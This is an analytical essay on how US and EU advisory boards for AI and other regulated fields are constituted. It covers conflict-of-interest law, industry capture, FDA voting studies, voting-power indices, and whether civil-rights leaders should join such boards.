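A board on critical infrastructure has good reasons to hold some meetings in private. If a utility describes a weak point in its control system at a public meeting, attackers could learn about it too. Rivals such as Nvidia and AMD sat on the same board and would be unlikely to discuss unreleased products in front of journalists. Members complained at their first meeting that companies were reluctant to share information even within their own industries.

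Privacy can also help the other members. A civil-rights leader may find it easier to accept a compromise on one paragraph if supporters don't see each draft and take it as a surrender. FACA also delays a board's first meeting, since an agency has to draft a charter, consult on it and give notice beforehand.

The usual reply to these security concerns is that most of them justify closing particular sessions, which the Federal Advisory Committee Act already allows. Attackers gain nothing from an agenda, an attendance list or a record of who had a financial interest in which item. The board's main product was a public guide of mostly general advice, and publishing an early draft of its advice on bias testing seems unlikely to have endangered infrastructure such as power stations.

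The argument about frankness is harder to answer, because the Sunshine Act does not allow a meeting to be closed just so that members can speak freely. A department that thinks frankness is essential has to rely on private drafting groups or an exemption. But this department cited the sensitivity of the subject, not the need for frankness, and a complete exemption looks much too broad if sensitivity is the only reason for it.

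### Representatives and special government employees

FACA deals with committees, but their members are subject to a separate body of law, under which the capacity in which someone serves matters a great deal.

Special government employees are temporary officials, paid or unpaid, whom an agency expects to work no more than 130 days in a year. On an advisory committee, they give independent judgment. The main conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, applies to them much as it does to permanent staff. The law makes it a crime for them to take part personally and substantially in an official matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse, a minor child or an employer.

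Representative members are not government employees, so section 208 does not bind them. The Office of Government Ethics draws the same distinction in its guidance. The reasoning is that an agency invites representatives to speak for a particular interest. Nobody expects the head of an airline to be neutral about airlines, and other members can take that into account.

Representative status also suits civil-rights leaders. Wiley could put the Leadership Conference's position to the board and report back to its member organisations. As a special government employee, she would have owed the department her own best judgment, even where it differed from those organisations' views.

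Under the ethics office's guidance, an agency also should not call people representatives if it really wants them for their personal expertise. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that some agencies were doing this, and so were skipping the conflict checks that independent experts should go through. Biden had asked for "AI experts" in his order, and Homeland Security had promised in its notice that the board would be diverse in "professional and technical expertise". Both phrases sound more like descriptions of independent advisers than of representatives. It is not obvious what interest Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, was on the board to represent.

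The department decided that no board member would serve as a special government employee. The board's exemption from FACA did not require this, since section 871 expressly allows special government employees on exempted committees and lets officials grant them conflict waivers. Only members who were already federal officials, such as Prabhakar, remained bound by section 208.

### One executive under three sets of rules

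Suppose a company sells AI software that monitors electricity grids for faults. Its chief executive, who owns much of its stock, sits on a mixed board that is drafting guidance for utilities. One draft recommends that utilities buy only software that has passed a particular test. Only this company's product and one rival's have passed it.

| | The Homeland Security board's rules | FACA with special government employees | Warner's bill |
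|---|---|---|---|
| What the executive discloses | Nothing under the board's notice | Finances, in a report that normally stays confidential | All relevant financial and employment ties, in public |
| Who steps aside | Nobody has to | The executive, unless an official grants a waiver | The executive, from both discussion and vote |
| What the public sees | The finished guidance, and whatever a FOIA request turns up | Notice, minutes, drafts and any open part of the meeting | Notice, minutes and disclosures, but not closed sessions |

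Under the Homeland Security board's rules, the executive could propose the test, argue for it and vote for it. The other members would know who the executive worked for, but not necessarily that the company's product was one of only two to qualify. If somebody noticed the conflict, the Secretary could ask the executive to leave the room or dismiss them from the board.

Section 208 covers only a "particular matter", meaning one that focuses on specific parties or on a distinct class of them, so the middle column is less strict than it looks. Advice on which grid software to buy would very probably qualify, but broad advice to all sixteen infrastructure sectors probably would not. An executive serving as a special government employee could therefore have worked on much of the November 2024 framework, although its recommendations to AI developers are closer to being a particular matter.

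Federal ethics regulations relax the rule further for members of FACA committees, who may take part in a matter if it affects their employer only in the way it affects similar companies. This exemption would not cover the executive in this example because, with two qualifying products, the company gains something other vendors don't. The exemption also does not cover stock the adviser owns. Chief executives usually own a lot of company stock, so they need waivers more often than a salaried engineer from the same firm. To grant a waiver, the appointing official certifies in writing that the committee's need for the person outweighs the potential conflict. The public can generally request a copy.

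Warner's recusal clause covers only a direct and material benefit. It is easier to apply here, where only two products qualify, than to a rule that benefits every developer. The executive would also have to report the appearance of a conflict, which section 208 does not cover. Readers could look up the executive's stake. But they might never hear the argument about the test, because a discussion of how each product performed could involve proprietary business information, and the board could close that discussion to the public.

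### Warner's Artificial Intelligence Risk Board

The disclosure and recusal rules are the strongest part of the bill, and the penalty for breaking the conflict policy is mandatory removal from the board. But the text before the U.S. Senate has the board write that policy, within the minimum terms above, so experts from AI companies would help decide what counts as a direct benefit to their employers. The bill also does not say whether outside members would be representatives or special government employees, so it is unclear whether section 208 would apply to them as well.

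The membership clause sets no numbers, so the Commerce Secretary could appoint many experts with ties to AI companies, few without them and nobody from a civil-rights group. The board's members elect the chair, who nominates a replacement when someone leaves early. The replacement should come from the same category "to the extent practicable", and a majority of the board must approve. The first appointments could therefore shape the board for years, since members serve terms of up to three years and can renew once.

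Members would also need security clearances, at Top Secret level where appropriate. Anyone denied a clearance would have to leave, as would anyone the Commerce Secretary restricts from classified information. The bill sets no standard for that restriction, so a Secretary could use it to remove a critic without finding any misconduct. The clearance requirement might also deter some civil-rights leaders, particularly those whose organisations campaign against government surveillance, because a clearance involves a background investigation and lifelong limits on what its holder can say.

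The board would give public notice of meetings and keep minutes, as under FACA, but it could close a session for more reasons. These include classified material, security vulnerabilities, threat information, companies' proprietary information and anything else that FOIA exempts from disclosure, such as government deliberations. FACA also used FOIA's exemptions until 1976. Congress then replaced them with the Sunshine Act's grounds, which do not include deliberations, after agencies had closed meetings simply because members would be deliberating. Warner may not have intended it, but the wording would let a Secretary try to close meetings for that reason again.

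These details matter because the board's tests would help determine which models the bill's access rule covers. In *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), the law firm King & Spalding calls the arrangement "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". By the firm's account, a provider that withheld access could face fines of at least $100,000 a day, but the government could not block the release or require the provider to fix what the testers found.

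The bill was introduced in the U.S. Senate as S. 5061 on 21 July 2026 and has made little progress. PolicySoup's *Improve the tracking and processing of security and safety incidents and risks* (2026) shows it in the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The American Institute of Physics tracker *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) listed no co-sponsors. Within days of the bill's introduction, King & Spalding thought it unlikely to pass in its current form before the end of the session.

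S. 5061 is easily confused with another of Warner's bills, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026. Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass that second bill by unanimous consent, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked the request by objecting (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Cruz also chairs the committee that has S. 5061.

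That same day, Donald Trump met AI executives at the White House. House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counted three serious bills on frontier AI in Congress by 4 December, and S. 5061 was not one of them. Unless both chambers pass S. 5061 before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and Warner will have to reintroduce it.

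### Appointing, removing and excluding members

Warner would let people from AI companies join a board and then manage their conflicts of interest. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) takes a broadly similar approach to boards that AI companies set up to oversee themselves. Its options also work reasonably well for government boards, with the minister in place of the company.

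Schuett and colleagues pay most attention to the first appointments, since a bad choice can end a board before it begins work. Google closed its external AI council a week after announcing it, following protests about two members. Schuett and colleagues suggest that a formation committee with enough time and expertise should often choose the first members. The board would then choose their successors, so that the company could not gradually steer it. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, works roughly like this, and members of the public can suggest candidates.

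Schuett and colleagues would require both a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, to remove a member. Nobody should lose a seat over the substance of a decision. Members with a conflict of interest would have to abstain from the vote. The Homeland Security board had none of these protections.

If members of a mixed board choose their successors and companies start with 13 of 22 seats, companies will have a majority in every later vote on who joins. Successors would be independent of the minister but not of the industry. A rule that each group fills its own vacancies would stop companies from choosing everyone's successors, but it would also lock in the original ratio.

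In *Putting collective intelligence to the enforcement of the Digital Services Act* (2023), Suzanne Vergnolle, a law professor in Paris, proposes an expert group to help the European Commission enforce the EU's main law on online platforms. Companies could not be permanent members, and neither could law firms or consultancies, which might represent them indirectly. The group would have about 30 members, most of them from civil-society organisations, alongside independent experts and public officials. Academics could join after checks that include whether industry pays for their research.

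She gives four reasons for excluding industry:

- The companies are the ones the group helps to police. They should have no say in which practices or firms the Commission investigates, especially when the target might be a competitor.
- They already have plenty of access through other committees and their lobbying budgets, so seats here would add to the risk of capture.
- Some don't take part in good faith. In one expert group, an interviewee told her, industry representatives came to listen and then refused to answer questions.
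- A group with too many conflicting interests may not be able to do its job.

The third reason rests on a few interviews, and bad behaviour by members justifies rules on behaviour as much as it justifies exclusion. The first reason is much stronger, but it applies to enforcement. Vergnolle accepts that companies make useful contributions when a group is drafting standards or codes of conduct, which is closer to what the Homeland Security board did. Her argument therefore gives little reason to remove the 13 companies from that board, which wrote voluntary guidance. It applies more strongly to the affiliated seats on Warner's board, where an expert from one developer could favour a threshold that covered a rival's next model but not the employer's own.

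Vergnolle wants to keep access to what companies know, so her group could invite them as outside experts when it needed them. In the grid-software example, the chief executive would explain how the test works, take questions and leave before members discussed whether to recommend it. This would deal with most of the conflict and still give the board some technical knowledge. But a witness who comes for an afternoon can hold back whatever nobody thinks to ask about, and is not there to correct members who misunderstand a technical point in the next draft. The company would also have less reason to feel bound by the result, which is a drawback when the guidance is voluntary.

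## How much do industry members shape the advice?

Vergnolle's case for keeping companies off a board assumes that members with a commercial interest change its advice, as do rules on recusal. This assumption is hard to check for the Homeland Security board because its drafts and any votes are not public. Most of the evidence comes from interviews about AI policy in general and from older committees, especially those that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new drugs.

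### What counts as capture

Researchers define "regulatory capture" more narrowly than people who use it, as many often do, as another word for lobbying. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) count a policy outcome as capture only if it goes against the public interest and industry influence produced it through some identifiable mechanism. By this definition, a company that talks officials into a good rule has influenced them without capture, and a bad rule written with no help from industry is an ordinary policy failure.

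By this definition, counting chief executives can't show capture. A critic of the Homeland Security board's framework would have to show that a different text would have served the public better, and that the board didn't write it because of its company members. Even the first point is contentious, since the experts Wei and colleagues asked about what AI regulation should achieve gave 14 different goals, from preventing harm to legal certainty.

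It is also unclear whether industry capture would make AI rules stricter or weaker. In the economist George Stigler's classic 1971 theory, established firms want strict rules because they keep new competitors out. The open-source developers who had no seat on the Homeland Security board feared something similar. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about the reverse, that industry would get weak rules or none. Only three mentioned companies using AI policy against competitors, and one of them thought regulatory barriers hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars.

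### How a seat turns into influence

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, a few months before the board existed, with congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. None of the interviewees then worked for a developer of general-purpose models. The researchers showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy in 13, control of information in 9, and the status of industry figures in 7. Industry can exert all four kinds of influence through a seat on an advisory board.

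An executive at a European think tank told Wei and colleagues that the agenda-setting stage, before anyone drafts a proposal, may be the most important because it fixes what the law will look like. Advisory board members are often present at that stage, and a company executive among them can offer the company's own practices as the starting text. Interviewees gave the examples of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risk as its models become more capable, and the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House in 2023. A former congressional staffer said this approach appeals to a large company because, if its existing practice becomes the rule, it has nothing new to pay for, while its competitors have to catch up.

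A company can control information simply by leaving something out. Suppose it accurately tells a mixed board that its software finds 98 percent of faults in an electricity grid, but doesn't mention that false alarms are concentrated in older neighbourhoods, where the sensors are poor. A civil-rights member would care a great deal about that pattern but would have no reason to suspect it and no way to look it up.

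The framing of a problem also affects who can speak on it with authority. A tenants' lawyer and an engineer can both comment on whether a utility should let software disconnect a household, but what error rate the software should have is mostly a question for the engineer. The former staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", where they know more and can produce more statistics than their opponents. A British policy expert added that this can leave an issue in which many groups have a stake to technicians.

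A seat can also give executives access to officials. The Homeland Security board was to meet the Secretary every quarter, and one interviewee in Europe thought politicians adopt executives' views partly because they like being near "the cool tech CEO". But a seat may add little to the access executives already have. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023, and the head of Microsoft could probably have met Secretary Mayorkas without joining the board. The regular meetings may have been worth more to members from small nonprofits.

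These interviews are good evidence of what informed people worry about, but weaker evidence of how often it happens. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees for their expertise rather than at random, asked only about harmful influence, and gave them a list of mechanisms to react to, which makes the listed mechanisms easier to name. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. Wei and colleagues discuss advisory bodies specifically only in a footnote. They suggest there that too many industry seats on advisory councils could enable capture, citing one interviewee and an earlier publication, and mention the Homeland Security board for comparison.

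### Counting capture in the news

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to map the whole range of tactics and sorted them into 27 mechanisms in five groups: direct influence on policy, conflicting roles (such as an official who owns shares in a company the government regulates), pressure on other firms, evasion of the law, and influence over research and public debate. Two researchers separately read the same 100 news articles, marked the mechanisms they saw, and settled their differences by discussion, ending up with 249 instances.

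A seat on a mixed board does not fit neatly into Birhane and colleagues' scheme. The closest mechanism is direct involvement in rulemaking, but they limit that to involvement without a legal mandate or authorisation, and Biden had ordered the creation of the Homeland Security board. "Ethics washing", posing as a guardian of safety without taking meaningful action, would fit a company that joined for the publicity and changed nothing, but showing this would require evidence of what the company did after joining.

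Mayorkas's own remarks fit better. When he presented the framework, he warned that premature rules could suffocate inventiveness. This resembles the most common justification in the articles, found in 16 of the 100, that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues treat a government's adoption of industry's framing as a mechanism in itself. But plenty of officials believe regulation stifles innovation without a company persuading them, and Mayorkas may have believed it before he appointed anyone.

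Coding news articles cannot establish that sort of cause. A reporter can find out that a company met a minister, but usually not what the minister would have decided without the meeting. Reporters also miss much of what happens in private meetings, where the Homeland Security board did its work. Birhane and colleagues write that they do not measure how much capture occurs and that their results are not evidence of causal effects on regulation. The 249 instances are reported conduct, some of which may have achieved nothing.

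The count also depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from a collection that experts had built while following the subject, and 75 from Reuters coverage of the periods around three AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first set and 3 percent of the second. Labeling the articles also took a lot of interpretation, since the two readers of each article initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The taxonomy is still useful as a list of things to look for if the board's papers ever become public.

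### The case for company members

Wei and colleagues themselves say that some industry participation is inevitable and desirable, particularly in AI, where officials lack expertise and cannot see inside the most advanced systems. Regulators in other fields also need information from companies. Redert and Bursens (2024), in *Understanding bias better*, note that regulators stay close to companies partly to learn whether existing rules work and are being followed.

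The same person often provides both helpful and self-interested information. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues about a congressional hearing to which a cryptocurrency exchange sent former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. They gave Congress useful facts mixed with points that suited their employer. Excluding them would have removed the useful facts along with the self-serving points. Supporters of mixed boards would say it is better to seat industry members beside people who can challenge them.

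A second argument is that industry's involvement makes the advice practical, as Mayorkas said it did for the framework. This matters more for voluntary guidance than for law. A recommendation protects nobody if a utility can't carry it out with the staff and software it has. Companies find such problems quickly because they would have to live with them. They may also be more willing to follow advice they helped write.

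Company members may also restrain each other. One European interviewee described a possible form of capture in which the rules shift duties from the companies that develop general-purpose models to the businesses that deploy them. Delta and Occidental Petroleum are deployers, so their chief executives had good reason to resist such advice on the Homeland Security board. A rival chipmaker is also better placed than a civil-rights lawyer to notice if Nvidia leaves something out. This protection disappears when all the companies want the same thing, such as for guidance to stay voluntary.

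These arguments are strong reasons to include companies on the board, but much weaker reasons to include ten technology chief executives, since the tenth probably knew little that the other nine did not. On some questions, other employees may be better informed than the chief executive. For example, an engineer who runs a developer's safety tests could say more about which ones fail.

### Who gets a seat, and who can use it

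Business groups dominated the European Commission's advisory committees, but Rasmussen and Gross (2014) found in *Biased access?* that they did not generally have an advantage over other kinds of group in selection. The study linked committee membership to data on interest groups registered with the EU, so that it could compare the groups that got seats with those that might have. Rasmussen and Gross argue that companies' share of the seats, which critics often treat as proof that officials favour them, means little without such a benchmark.

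Business groups can dominate a committee even when they are no more likely than other groups to get a seat. Suppose 70 of 100 registered groups represent business and the other 30 are charities, unions and similar organizations. If business groups get 14 of a committee's 20 seats and the others get 6, business groups dominate the committee, although one in five groups of each kind got a seat.

The Commission favoured groups organised at European level, especially for its permanent committees. Larger lobbying budgets also helped groups gain access, though some types of group benefited more than others, and business access varied considerably between policy areas. Vikberg (2020), in *Interest group access to Commission expert groups varies substantially across policy areas*, later reached a similar conclusion, finding some broad evidence of a business advantage but large differences between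 areas. The evidence therefore doesn't support a general claim that companies always crowd out cause groups, and an average across policy areas can't establish that they don't do so in a particular one.

Even-handed selection reproduces any imbalance in the pool of applicants. If companies can afford to set up more groups than consumers can, a committee that mirrors the register will have more members from industry. Nobody can compare the Homeland Security board with its applicants in this way, because Mayorkas chose its members without an applicant pool.

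Redert and Bursens studied what happens after selection by interviewing 13 members of the councils that advise the EU's financial supervisors. Those councils have more leverage than the Homeland Security board had, because the supervisors must report how they used the advice or why they did not. Members said they were willing to put consensus ahead of their own interests. But the consumer representatives often lacked the inside information, money and staff to contribute to highly technical proposals, and the councils' work tended to favour business despite their diverse membership.

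Thirteen interviews can't show that the final advice changed, but the interviewees describe an ordinary problem. A large company can hand a long draft to its lawyers and policy staff overnight, while the head of a small nonprofit may have to read it alone between other meetings. A convener could partly fix this fairly cheaply by paying for a technical adviser who works only for the cause groups.

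### Ties and votes on drug committees

FDA advisory committees provide the best numbers because their members vote on specific questions about a specific product and the agency records their financial interests. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) covers 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast on 1,168 questions at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It compares members who had ties to the drug's sponsor, the company seeking approval, with members who had no ties to any affected firm.

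The results are odds ratios, which compare two kinds of member by their odds of voting for the sponsor. These odds are the chance of voting for the sponsor divided by the chance of voting against. The last column converts each ratio into a percentage, assuming members without ties would split evenly on the question.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the sponsor, against 50% with no ties |
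|---|---|---|
| Any financial interest in the sponsor alone | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 60% |
| Interests in both the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 54% |
| A place on an advisory board for the sponsor alone | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 83% |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if ties made no difference, so the second row is quite compatible with no effect. Favourable votes were associated with exclusive ties to the sponsor, but not with ties spread across competing firms. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?*, the Milbank Quarterly's announcement of the study, adds that members who had an ownership stake only in the sponsor, or gave paid talks only for it, were also more likely to vote in its favour.

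Pham-Kanter's data show that ties and votes are correlated, which is enough to justify disclosure. But the figure for advisory boards does not prove that the boards changed anyone's mind, because a drug company may well invite doctors who already think highly of its drug. The data also do not show how much of the correlation would disappear if the payments stopped.

The results of later work are less clear. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a consistent but weak link between conflicts of interest and votes for approval when it used the FDA's narrow definition of a conflict. With a broader definition, the link was negative. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, 2026) reviewed 18 studies and called the evidence on members' votes mixed.

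The pattern was much more consistent among people who spoke at the public part of the meetings. Speakers with financial ties were more likely to give favourable testimony in every comparison, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. This is a problem for the proposal to take away companies' seats and invite them as witnesses instead. The companies would lose their votes, but the board would still hear slanted testimony and would still need someone able to question it.

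Excluding people with industry ties can also cause problems. Cooper and Golec found that after Congress passed a law that effectively kept conflicted experts off the drug committees, members' average expertise fell sharply. Votes for approval rose, which the law's supporters presumably did not want. If a similar rule removed everyone with company ties from an AI board, the remaining members might have less expertise and be easier to impress.

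A small average effect can still decide a close vote. Pink Sheet's *Cancer Accelerated Approval On Trial* describes six votes on whether three cancer immunotherapies should keep certain approved uses. Members with conflict-of-interest waivers voted to keep the uses more than three-quarters of the time, and the other members did so two-thirds of the time. Without the members who had waivers, one of the six results would have been different. Advisory committee votes don't bind the FDA, but *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, which covers 2010 to 2021, found that the agency acted in line with its advisers in most cases.

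Most FDA advisers are outside scientists for whom company work is a sideline, while a chief executive on a mixed AI board works for one company full time and usually owns part of it. By Pham-Kanter's distinction, that is about as exclusive as a tie can be. But a drug committee answers a narrow question on which the sponsor may stand to gain or lose a great deal of money, while the Homeland Security board wrote general advice for sixteen sectors. Members of the AI board could therefore be more biased on average but have less opportunity to act on it.

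The public's representatives may also have industry ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38 percent of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that took money from drug companies, and at 11 percent, the group's funders included the sponsor of the drug under review. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether this affected votes or discussion, and they probably missed some ties because not every group publishes its donors. A convener of a mixed board should at least ask its civil-rights and public-interest members whether AI companies fund their organisations.

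### Seats and voting power

A bloc's share of the seats can be a poor guide to its power in a vote. Two American scholars, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, proposed a better measure in 1954. In their model, blocs join a coalition one at a time, and the bloc whose votes first give the coalition enough to win is called pivotal. A bloc's Shapley-Shubik index is the share of all possible orderings in which it is pivotal.

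If the board's 22 members in April 2024 each voted with others of their kind, technology companies would have 10 votes, infrastructure and defence companies 3, civil society (the civil-rights, public-interest and think-tank members) 5, public officials 3 and the academic 1. A simple majority is 12. The five blocs can join a coalition in 120 different orders, and the pivotal bloc in each order is the one that brings the total to 12 or more. If civil society joins first, then the officials, then technology, the total goes from 5 to 8 to 18, so technology is pivotal. If infrastructure and defence companies join first, then the officials, civil society and the academic, the total goes from 3 to 6 to 11 to 12, so the academic is pivotal.

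The table gives the result for all 120 orders, along with an invented board on which technology and civil society have seven seats each.

| Bloc | Seats in April 2024 | Index | Seats on the invented board | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | 10 | 66/120 (55%) | 7 | 38/120 (32%) |
| Infrastructure and defence | 3 | 16/120 (13%) | 4 | 28/120 (23%) |
| Civil society | 5 | 16/120 (13%) | 7 | 38/120 (32%) |
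| Public officials | 3 | 16/120 (13%) | 3 | 8/120 (7%) |
| Academic | 1 | 6/120 (5%) | 1 | 8/120 (7%) |

Technology had 45 percent of the seats in April 2024, but would have had 55 percent of the voting power if each group had voted as a bloc. It needed only two more votes to reach the required 12, and any bloc except the academic one could supply them. Its opponents needed all four of the other blocs. Civil society's five votes would have given it no more power than the officials' three, because the extra two could never have changed the result. If Hewitt and Wiley, the two leaders of civil-rights organisations, had voted separately from the other three civil-society members, technology's share of the power would have risen to 63 percent, and the pair's would have been about 8 percent.

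If all the companies had voted together, their 13 votes would have been a majority, giving them all the power and everyone else none. On the invented board, the same alliance has 11 votes, one short of a majority, and a power index of 75 percent. A convener who wants to limit industry's power therefore has to consider how often airlines and AI developers will agree, as well as how many seats each gets.

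The voting rule matters nearly as much. If the April 2024 board had needed 15 votes, roughly two-thirds, civil society's index would have almost doubled to 25 percent. But technology's would have risen slightly to 58 percent, and it would have gained a veto, since the other blocs had only 12 votes between them. If decisions had to be unanimous, each of the five blocs would have had 20 percent. The board may have worked more like that in practice, since Mayorkas said that all 23 members at the time supported the framework. Consensus gives every group some power to hold out for changes, but it also lets the companies block anything they strongly dislike.

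The example assumes bloc voting and majority rule. A governor, a mayor and a White House science adviser might not vote alike, and Microsoft and Alphabet might not either. The index also treats every order of joining as equally likely, although some alliances are far more natural than others.

Industry members may also shape the advice by persuading other members. Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, used transcripts of FDA committee meetings to estimate the effect of discussion and found that it makes the committees' decisions significantly more accurate. Members evidently learn from each other before they vote, so a respected engineer, or a civil-rights lawyer with a good example, may change several other members' votes.

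The index doesn't measure control of the agenda. Suppose most members want developers to publish the results of their bias tests, but the draft offers only a choice between sharing the results with customers and not sharing them at all. The board votes for sharing with customers, perhaps unanimously, and never votes on the option most members preferred. Whoever wrote the draft had more influence than any bloc in the table. Mayorkas picked the members of the Homeland Security board and chaired its meetings, but he had no vote, so his index would be zero.

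## What do civil-rights leaders gain and risk by joining?

The five civil-society members of the Homeland Security board could not have outvoted the technology companies by themselves, and nobody had to follow the advice they helped write. They joined anyway, just as leaders of similar groups have joined advisory panels run by single companies. Those company panels offer better evidence on whether joining is worthwhile, because several members have quit and published their reasons. But they differ from a mixed board in whom a resignation affects. Resigning from a company's panel puts pressure on the company, which decides whether to follow the advice, while resigning from a government board mostly embarrasses the minister and does little to embarrass the companies.

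### What members get from a seat

Nine of the outside experts on Axon's AI ethics board resigned in June 2022, and their resignation statement is one of the best defences of joining such a board. Axon makes Taser stun guns and other police equipment, and the board's members specialised in technology, policing and privacy. *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (Policing Project, 2022) lists decisions they believed they had influenced. Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products, withdrawn a tool that gathered data from social media, and promoted legislation to control licence-plate readers. It had also created a coalition of community leaders to comment on its products, after the board insisted that Axon's ultimate customers should be communities and not the police.

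Axon may have had other reasons for some of these decisions, and people who have given years to a board want to think it did some good. But members who resign in anger have little reason to flatter the company.

They also valued the "unparalleled view" that membership gave them of what police-technology companies were making and, more importantly, considering making. They could then warn legislators, activists and police departments. A civil-rights group that hears about a product a year before launch can commission research or ask for changes while the design is still easy to alter.

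A third benefit is a public record of objections. A few weeks before the resignations, Axon's board had voted 8 to 4 against even a small trial of drones armed with Tasers, and it had started work on a public report about the proposal. When the company announced a much bigger drone plan, outsiders could see that most of its advisers had opposed the smaller one. The Homeland Security board published no votes or dissents, so its civil-rights members got little of this benefit. Anyone considering a seat should ask whether members may publish a dissent and how much of what they learn they can share outside the board.

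### Co-optation and lost time

The sociologist Philip Selznick gave the classic account of co-optation in his 1949 book on the Tennessee Valley Authority, a US federal agency. He described how an organisation protects itself by bringing potential opponents into its leadership. The newcomers sometimes gain real power, but in other cases they share public responsibility for decisions that other people still make.

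The convener of a voluntary scheme needs the companies' cooperation, so the companies have a good chance of changing the text. It needs the board's civil-rights members mainly for their knowledge and reputation, and it benefits from that reputation as soon as it publishes the membership list. Those members may still win changes, and the Homeland Security board's framework did include passages on discrimination, but the convener can cite their presence without showing that they changed anything.

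Meetings also take time that an organisation could spend on lawsuits, research or campaigns. The NAACP Legal Defense Fund (LDF), a civil-rights law organisation, said it had put "a great deal of time and resources" into advising Meta over nearly a decade.

Membership can also discourage leaders from criticizing the board's work. A leader who has endorsed a set of guidelines will find it awkward to attack them a year later, even if companies are using them to argue against a law.

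### How a threat to leave strengthens a member

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman compared two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Someone who can leave easily may not bother to complain, but Hirschman also argued that complaints carry more weight when the organisation's leaders believe the person might leave.

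Civil-rights members have more influence when the convener thinks they might resign. Suppose they want a board to recommend that developers publish their bias tests. Agreeing would do the convener 10 units of harm by causing trouble with the companies, and a public resignation would do 40 units of harm to its reputation. If the convener thinks the chance of a resignation is one in ten, refusing does 4 units of harm on average, so it refuses. If it thinks the chance is one in two, refusing does 20 units of harm on average, so it agrees. In general, the convener should agree when *p* × *d* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance of a resignation, *d* is the harm a resignation would do, and *c* is the harm from agreeing.

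Members can make their resignation more likely by stating publicly, before they join, what would make them leave. They can make it more damaging by agreeing to leave together. Suppose meeting the members' demand would do the convener 10 units of harm. If three resignations would do 120 units of damage, even a one-in-ten chance of them gives the convener reason to agree, because the expected damage is 12 units. If a resignation would do less than 10 units of damage, the convener will refuse even if the resignation is certain.

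Hirschman also argued that critics who never leave can lose influence, drawing on a former official's account of how Lyndon Johnson's administration treated doubters about the Vietnam War. Colleagues welcomed each doubter as the resident critic, which eased the doubter's conscience and made the objections predictable and easy to discount. A civil-rights leader who raises concerns about bias at every meeting but endorses every text the board produces could end up in the same position.

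Resignation has limits, particularly on boards that deal with infrastructure. Hirschman pointed out that people cannot fully escape a public good or a public harm by leaving the organisation responsible for it. A civil-rights leader can resign from a board on electricity, but the people the leader speaks for still need the grid. A member can also use resignation only once, and loses access to drafts by doing so.

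In July 2020, a group of organisations urged five members of Meta's Oversight Board to demand "real authority to act now, or publicly step down" (Accountable Tech, *Advocacy Groups Release Open Letter*, 2020). Facebook, as Meta was then called, had said the board would not start work until late autumn. The board went on to hear cases for years, which makes it a useful comparison with the groups that later stopped working with Meta.

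### Meta's civil rights advisory group

Civil-rights organisations had been pressing Facebook for years before the break in 2025. In the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Readout of Civil Rights Leaders Call with Facebook* (2020), the heads of LDF and the Leadership Conference called the company's recent changes "incremental" and said they would keep pushing. The next day, civil-rights groups responded to an audit of the company's civil-rights record. In *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit Shows Need for Reforms* (2020), they said the audit had exposed problems they already knew about and told Facebook to adopt the recommendations quickly.

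Meta consulted a group of outside organisations on how its policies affected marginalised communities. Two members later called the arrangement "informal". It seems to have given members access to the company but no firm right to be heard before it made decisions.

On 7 January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end professional fact-checking in the United States and rely on notes written by users. The company also loosened its rules on hateful conduct, including by letting users allege that people were mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation. Meta cut back its diversity programmes in the same period. Law360's *Meta Civil Rights Atty To Exit Amid Corporate Policy Changes* reported that the company's vice-president of civil rights was leaving after four years.

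Meta had not consulted the advisory group about the content rules. Twelve organisations complained to Zuckerberg a week later, in *Meta civil rights advisory group's grave concerns with content policy changes* (2025). They were "shocked and disappointed" to have been left out, and argued that "a bad process makes bad policy". Much of their letter was about the rules themselves. They argued that more abuse would drive people off Meta's services and so reduce free speech, and that users need reliable sources to correct false posts well. They ended by offering more advice.

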